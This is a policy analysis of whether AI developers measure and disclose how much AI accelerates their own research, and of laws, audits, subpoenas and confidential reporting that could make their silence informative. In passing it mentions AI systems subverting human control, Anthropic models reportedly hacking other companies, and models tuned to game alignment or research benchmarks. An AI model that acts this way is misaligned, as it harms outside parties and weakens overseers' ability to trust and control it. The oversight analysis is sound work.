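Meta, xAI and leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba don't appear to have published one either. They may have measured it without disclosing it, since they have no general obligation to do so. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on trial risk assessments, so they are sometimes willing to let outsiders assess them. But METR's home page features an assessment of only one company's acceleration, Anthropic's.

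The record of the two more open companies is the best guide to what the silent ones might know. OpenAI counted experiments for 20 months before it published a detailed report, and Anthropic monitored itself for acceleration before it described its measures publicly. If other developers behave similarly, many of them probably have relevant data. But the silent companies may differ. A developer whose staff use AI less has less reason to study the effect, and one trying to catch up may prefer to have its researchers work on models.

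It's even less clear what the silent developers' figures would be. A company such as Meta answers to both investors and regulators. Chinese developers also answer to a different government, which might welcome a high speedup. Outsiders who don't know which audience matters most to a developer can't tell whether its silence should raise or lower their estimate of its speedup.

OpenAI's report has made it harder for other developers to claim plausibly that they don't know where to start or have nothing to measure. They could sort their staff's use of AI with the same public classification of research tasks, which Epoch AI developed, or count experiments per researcher as OpenAI did. They could still avoid making an overall estimate.

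### Which explanation fits each developer

Anthropic measured more as an unwelcome result became more likely, whereas a developer practising strategic non-measurement would have measured less. In February it relied partly on a small survey, in August it gave outsiders extensive access while its private estimate was close to its threshold, and by September it was publishing numerical estimates. Its April survey of 18 people was a loose measurement, but a company trying to avoid an awkward result would hardly have published the 4x figure in the same system card.

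This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because the theory predicts that developers will avoid measuring mainly when the results could place a heavy burden on them. Crossing Anthropic's threshold brings only a light burden, and OpenAI is probably still far from its threshold for a halt. The theory would face a harder test if OpenAI came close to that threshold.

| Developer | Explanation that fits best | What remains unknown |
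|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It withheld details as commercially sensitive, and in August may have played down an unfavourable estimate | Whether the redacted evidence points to a higher speedup |
| OpenAI | A precise total is too hard to measure, though a rough one should be possible | Whether it has made a rough estimate or surveyed its staff, and why it has published neither |
| Google DeepMind | None stands out, but it probably has enough data for a rough estimate | Whether anyone there has made one |
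| Meta, xAI and Chinese developers | None stands out | What they have measured, and which audience they most want to impress |

The two best-documented developers are also a biased sample. A developer that avoids measuring its speedup has little to publish and little reason to invite METR in, so outsiders know least about the developers most likely to support the theory. Suppose four out of ten developers avoided measuring, and only two of the other six published anything. Outsiders would find no strategic non-measurement among the two they could study, even though half of the developers that published nothing were doing it.

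## Rules and audits that would make silence informative

Outsiders know least about the developers that publish nothing, and better reports from Anthropic and OpenAI won't change that. In the model, what outsiders can infer from silence depends on how likely they think the developer is to have measured its speedup, whether they can see it measuring, and whether a developer with no figure can prove it has none. Whether a developer measures also depends on how much it would lose by not knowing its speedup. Rules and audits can change each of these factors.

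| What the remedy changes | Remedy | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' belief that the developer has measured | A duty to measure, or confidential reports to the government | Nobody can measure a research speedup precisely |
| Whether outsiders can see the measuring | An evaluator who may say what evidence exists | Developers may measure less if others are watching |
| Whether a developer can prove its ignorance | A subpoena, or questions under oath | A missing document doesn't prove that nobody knows |
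| What it costs not to know | A rule that treats an unmeasured speedup as a high one | It burdens some slow developers needlessly |

### A duty to measure

If developers must disclose only what they know, they have a reason not to measure. If the law requires them to measure, a developer that obeys it and stays silent has either tried and failed to get a result or is withholding one. If the required method gives a usable figure 90% of the time, p is 0.9, and a developer that wants to look fast can hide only speedups below 1.48, compared with 1.83 when p is 0.5. This holds even if the law lets developers withhold their results.

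If an auditor also confirmed which attempts had failed, developers without a figure could prove they had none, and unraveling would in theory be complete even without a duty to publish. A duty to publish would still be safer, because lenient readers and regulators that act only at a threshold both weaken unraveling.

OpenAI has proposed something close to this. Its September report repeats a view from its frontier policy blueprint, that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Unlike voluntary reports, such a law would cover the developers that now publish nothing.

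The proposal's weakness is that "progress toward RSI" could mean models' abilities, the amount of work that staff hand to them, or the pace of research. OpenAI's own report contains no speedup figure, yet it would presumably satisfy a loosely worded duty. The company also plans to balance transparency against protecting proprietary information, which would let it omit an awkward figure.

A law meant to reveal the research speedup would have to explicitly require developers to report it. The law could require a developer's best estimate, the range the developer considers plausible, and the evidence for both. It should also require the developer to state the baseline, since being twice as fast as last year differs from being twice as fast as it would be without AI.

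The main objection is that such a law would require developers to report a number nobody can measure well. Asking for a range instead partly answers this objection, but a developer could then write "between 1 and 3" and reveal nothing. An auditor would have to check whether the developer's records support a narrower range. If the records rule out everything below 1.6, a range that starts at 1 is misleading.

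Officials could also measure speedups themselves. In its March 2025 advice to the White House, METR recommended measuring how far the leading American developers had automated their research. A developer's wish not to know its speedup would matter much less if the government estimated it anyway. But officials would need the developer's data, and the developer would still decide what to record.

### What current laws require

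None of the main laws on advanced AI requires developers to measure their research speedup.

| Law or bill | What it asks about AI inside the company | Speedup measurement? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use of models, and regular summaries of any assessment of that risk | No | In force since January 2026 |
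| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, after amendments | No | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Assessment of serious risks, taking into account whether a model can automate AI research | No | In use since 2025, but voluntary |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill | Participation in a federal testing programme for advanced AI | No | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted |

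California's law comes closest to covering speedups, because it applies to models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. This rule alone would let a developer that assessed nothing send nothing, but the law also makes developers publish how they assess this risk, so they can't easily ignore it. They still choose the method, though, and may leave the speedup out.

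The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether they mention research speedups. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that publicly denied having any estimate of its speedup, while relying on one in its risk assessment, might break this rule, but it could avoid the problem by saying nothing.

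The European code covers the abilities of models, which can improve a lot without speeding up a company's research as much. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can show this in another way.

American federal policy has mostly concerned products. In May 2026 the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* objected that legislators were focused on tests before public release, while no federal framework addressed what happened inside the labs. In its September report, OpenAI promised to keep publishing "even without such a requirement", which implies that no law yet required the company to track its progress.

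Pre-release tests are a poor way to learn about speedups, because a developer can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it.

### Evaluators who can say what exists

An outside evaluator can tell the public that a developer has certain evidence without revealing what it contains. METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions in the November assessment works this way. METR says it described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in its table of evidence or in the text.

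A reader of the redacted assessment therefore knows that the evidence exists, so p is 1 for each item in the table, although Anthropic can still give commercial reasons for withholding an item. Outsiders are in a much better position than they were after Anthropic's February report, when METR disclosed that the report relied on non-public evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

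Under these terms, METR still found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, and readers still don't know what the missing evidence shows. A simple improvement would be to let the evaluator state whether the missing evidence points to a higher, lower, or similar speedup compared with the published evidence. Rivals would gain little from that answer, so commercial secrecy would not be a good enough reason for a developer to forbid it.

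#### How much an evaluator can see

In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

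With access like this, an evaluator can also make its own estimates from the developer's data, as METR did from Anthropic's private August report. A developer might keep its staff survey, code records and experiment logs apart so that nobody combines them, but it would gain little if an evaluator could combine them in a few weeks.

If assessments came only with product releases, a developer could delay one by not releasing its best model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise that covered companies instead of single models and was meant to be repeated periodically.

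#### Objections to outside access

Developers can refuse to let outsiders study their research speedup. Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including itself, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so a signatory that refuses them all will stand out. But the pledge doesn't oblige a company to let them study its research speedup. Anthropic may be willing to allow such a study while another signatory offers only tests of its products.

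Developers may also measure less if an evaluator will report whether they measured, since measuring openly doesn't improve their reputation on average. This matters less when a company needs the data to run its business, or when the evaluator can make its own estimate from ordinary records. In other cases, outside access probably works best together with a duty to measure.

Companies may also fear leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These measures reduce the risk but can't remove it. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in the first and probed METR's systems in the second, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

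Finally, the public has to trust the evaluator. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts, so that other scientists can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. She adds that publishing the evidence would let companies learn from each other's safety practices, since sharing detailed information privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult.

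This last advantage is also the main difficulty for speedups. Publishing enough detail for rivals to copy a safety method would help everyone, but similar detail about how AI speeds up training would help rivals go faster. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. For a speedup, evaluators could often publish the method and the result while withholding data on particular training techniques.

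### Telling only the government

Some information is too useful to competitors to publish but still useful to officials. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly in the form of totals or averages for the whole industry. They suggest four promising things to report:

- how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions
- incidents in which AI systems subvert human control
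- how companies divide their computing power
- what share of research spending goes on computing instead of people

None of these is a research speedup, and even all four together would give only a rough idea of one. Chan and colleagues list staff surveys and records of researchers' time among what companies should track, but not among their main candidates for government reports. A government that wanted to know the speedup would have to add at least one of the two to those reports.

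Confidential reports could still pressure developers to publish. If the law required every developer to report a speedup to the government, investors would know that each one had a figure, so p would be close to 1 for them as well, and unraveling would push all but the developers with the smallest speedups to publish. A confidential system therefore protects technical details better than a single overall figure, unless the law also forbids companies from publishing that figure.

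#### What averages would hide

If the government published only an industry average, the public would not learn which developer was fastest or whether any had passed a threshold. Suppose three developers have speedups of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.7. The average is 1.8, so a reader worried about speedups above 2 sees no cause for alarm.

Averages also give companies limited protection because there are so few companies. The developer with a speedup of 1.2 can use its own figure to work out that the other two average 2.1. If there were only two developers, each could work out the other's speedup exactly. Outsiders could make a similar calculation if an evaluator had published one company's figure.

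An average would still show a trend. If it rose from 1.8 to 2.4 in a year, the public would know that AI was speeding up research more than it had a year earlier, even if nobody could say where.

#### Whom the developer fears

According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledges that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, or could leak competitive information. To address these problems, METR suggests tiered disclosure, in which some information goes only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

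Confidential reporting deals well with leaks to competitors. It does less to stop developers from avoiding measurement if they mainly fear the government, since a confidential report of a high speedup could bring new restrictions just as a public one would. Developers could instead send the figures to a statistical office that could publish averages but not pass individual reports to the regulator. They would then have less reason to avoid measuring, but the regulator could no longer act on a particular company's report. Such a system suits a government that wants to follow the industry's pace more than one that wants to enforce a limit.

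### Subpoenas and sworn answers

Lawmakers can write to companies for information, but the companies don't have to answer. *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) reports that Casar led 21 members of Congress in August in requesting details of three incidents where Anthropic's models had hacked other companies. In a follow-up letter, his office called Anthropic's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning". The letters were not about speedups, but a company could be similarly unwilling to provide speedup data.

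After METR's assessment appeared, Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He argued that Congress should want to see the unredacted assessment and everything else the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, know about the subject.

This proposal fits Anthropic's case because METR has already established that the evidence exists. Congress could ask for specific items in METR's table, and Anthropic could not plausibly claim to have no evidence. Congress could also read the most sensitive items in private, which would limit the competitive harm of disclosure.

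If a developer has published nothing, a subpoena would mainly show whether it has an estimate. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that it does, and a search of its files would find an existing estimate 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the developer has an estimate falls to about 9%. Investors would then put its speedup at 1.98, up from 1.83 before the search and close to the 2 they would assign if they were certain it had no estimate.

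But a subpoena for documents covers only existing records and can't make a developer carry out a study. A developer that expected a subpoena might keep its estimates out of writing or stop making them. Honest testimony would also reveal informal knowledge that no document contains. A committee can ask a head of research under oath for a best guess, and can ask whether anybody at the company has made an estimate. The witness could still truthfully say "somewhere between 1 and 3", and the committee would find it hard to prove that the witness had privately thought 2.5.

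A subpoena to Anthropic alone could also give other developers a good reason to refuse evaluators. Congress would know what to ask for only because Anthropic gave METR more access than other developers have given. Sending the same questions to every leading developer would mostly avoid this problem. Congress would also learn more, since it knows less about what the others have measured.

### Making ignorance expensive

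Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies' own safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them.

This would make it harder for companies to ignore a threshold they had crossed, but could also give them more reason not to find out. The current thresholds mostly take effect when a company finds that it has crossed them. If governments only enforced the consequences more strictly, the burden B of finding a high speedup would rise, but a company would still lose little by not knowing its speedup.

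A law could avoid this by presuming that a developer has crossed the threshold until it shows otherwise. Suppose the threshold is a speedup of 2, which half of developers reach. A developer that doesn't measure is then certain to bear B, while one that measures has a 50% chance of bearing it. Measuring therefore lowers a developer's expected burden by B/2, whereas under a duty triggered by knowledge, measuring raises it by B/2.

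The presumption also changes which developers measure. Suppose staff can guess correctly 80% of the time whether the speedup is above 2. Measuring then saves a developer 0.8B on average if its staff believe the speedup is below 2, and 0.2B if they believe it is above 2. If a measurement costs 0.5B, only developers in the first group will measure. The rest bear the burden without measuring, and four out of five of them have a speedup above 2.

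The main objection to the rule is that the fifth bears a burden meant for faster developers because proving that it is slower would cost too much. A cheaper official method would reduce this problem. At a cost of 0.1B, even developers that believed they were fast would measure. A government could also start with a light burden, such as an outside review, so that a wrong presumption did less harm.

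A developer might also measure competently and get no clear answer. If the law automatically excused it from the full burden, developers would choose methods that rarely gave a clear answer. It would be better to excuse only developers that used an approved method, and to send an evaluator to make a separate estimate when that method failed.

### Metrics that developers can game or outgrow

Once a figure has legal consequences, developers have a reason to influence it. If a regulator counted code changes, a developer that wanted to look slow could combine ten small changes into one. Cotra notes that outsiders already struggle to tell whether models have simply been trained to do well on the benchmarks companies use to assess alignment. A developer could similarly tune models to benchmarks of research ability, or avoid doing so if it wanted a low score.

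Choosing among unbiased methods can distort the result just as much. Suppose the true speedup is 2, and each of three methods is equally likely to give 1.6, 2 or 2.4, independently of the others. Each method is right on average, but a developer that tries all three and reports only the lowest result will report 1.73 on average. A rule can prevent this by making the developer choose its method before it sees the results, or publish all three results.

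The problem is harder if the law allows new methods, as it probably must. OpenAI warns that its figures on agent use miss some of that use because its tools change so fast. Counts of code could also keep rising after code stopped being the main constraint. OpenAI's second report on research acceleration came out on 18 November, only ten weeks after the first. It added sections on how researchers allocate their time, what they think of using AI, and an index of model capability. A law that listed only the measures in the September report would already have missed these.

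Legislators could therefore put the question in the law and leave the methods to a technical body that revises them every year. The question might be how much longer the past six months of research would have taken without AI. Several measures would be better than one because, as Chan and colleagues note, they can make up for each other's weaknesses. An auditor could also choose some of the measures after the reporting period ends, so that developers would not know which ones to influence.

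The public can't see a trend if the method changes with every report. OpenAI has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and such standards would be hard to apply if companies measured their pace differently. A rule could require developers to keep one core measure for at least two years and to report results under both the old and new versions before changing it. A developer that wanted to drop a measure early could show the auditor evidence that the measure no longer worked.

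Developers should also have to keep the underlying records, such as survey answers, code histories and experiment logs. If someone finds a better way to estimate speedups in 2028, an auditor can apply it to data from 2026 and correct the earlier estimates. A developer that had chosen a flattering method would therefore risk being found out, and investigators could subpoena the records even if the developer had never calculated a speedup. The records would be expensive to protect and valuable to thieves, so the law might let developers store them on their own secure systems and give auditors access there.
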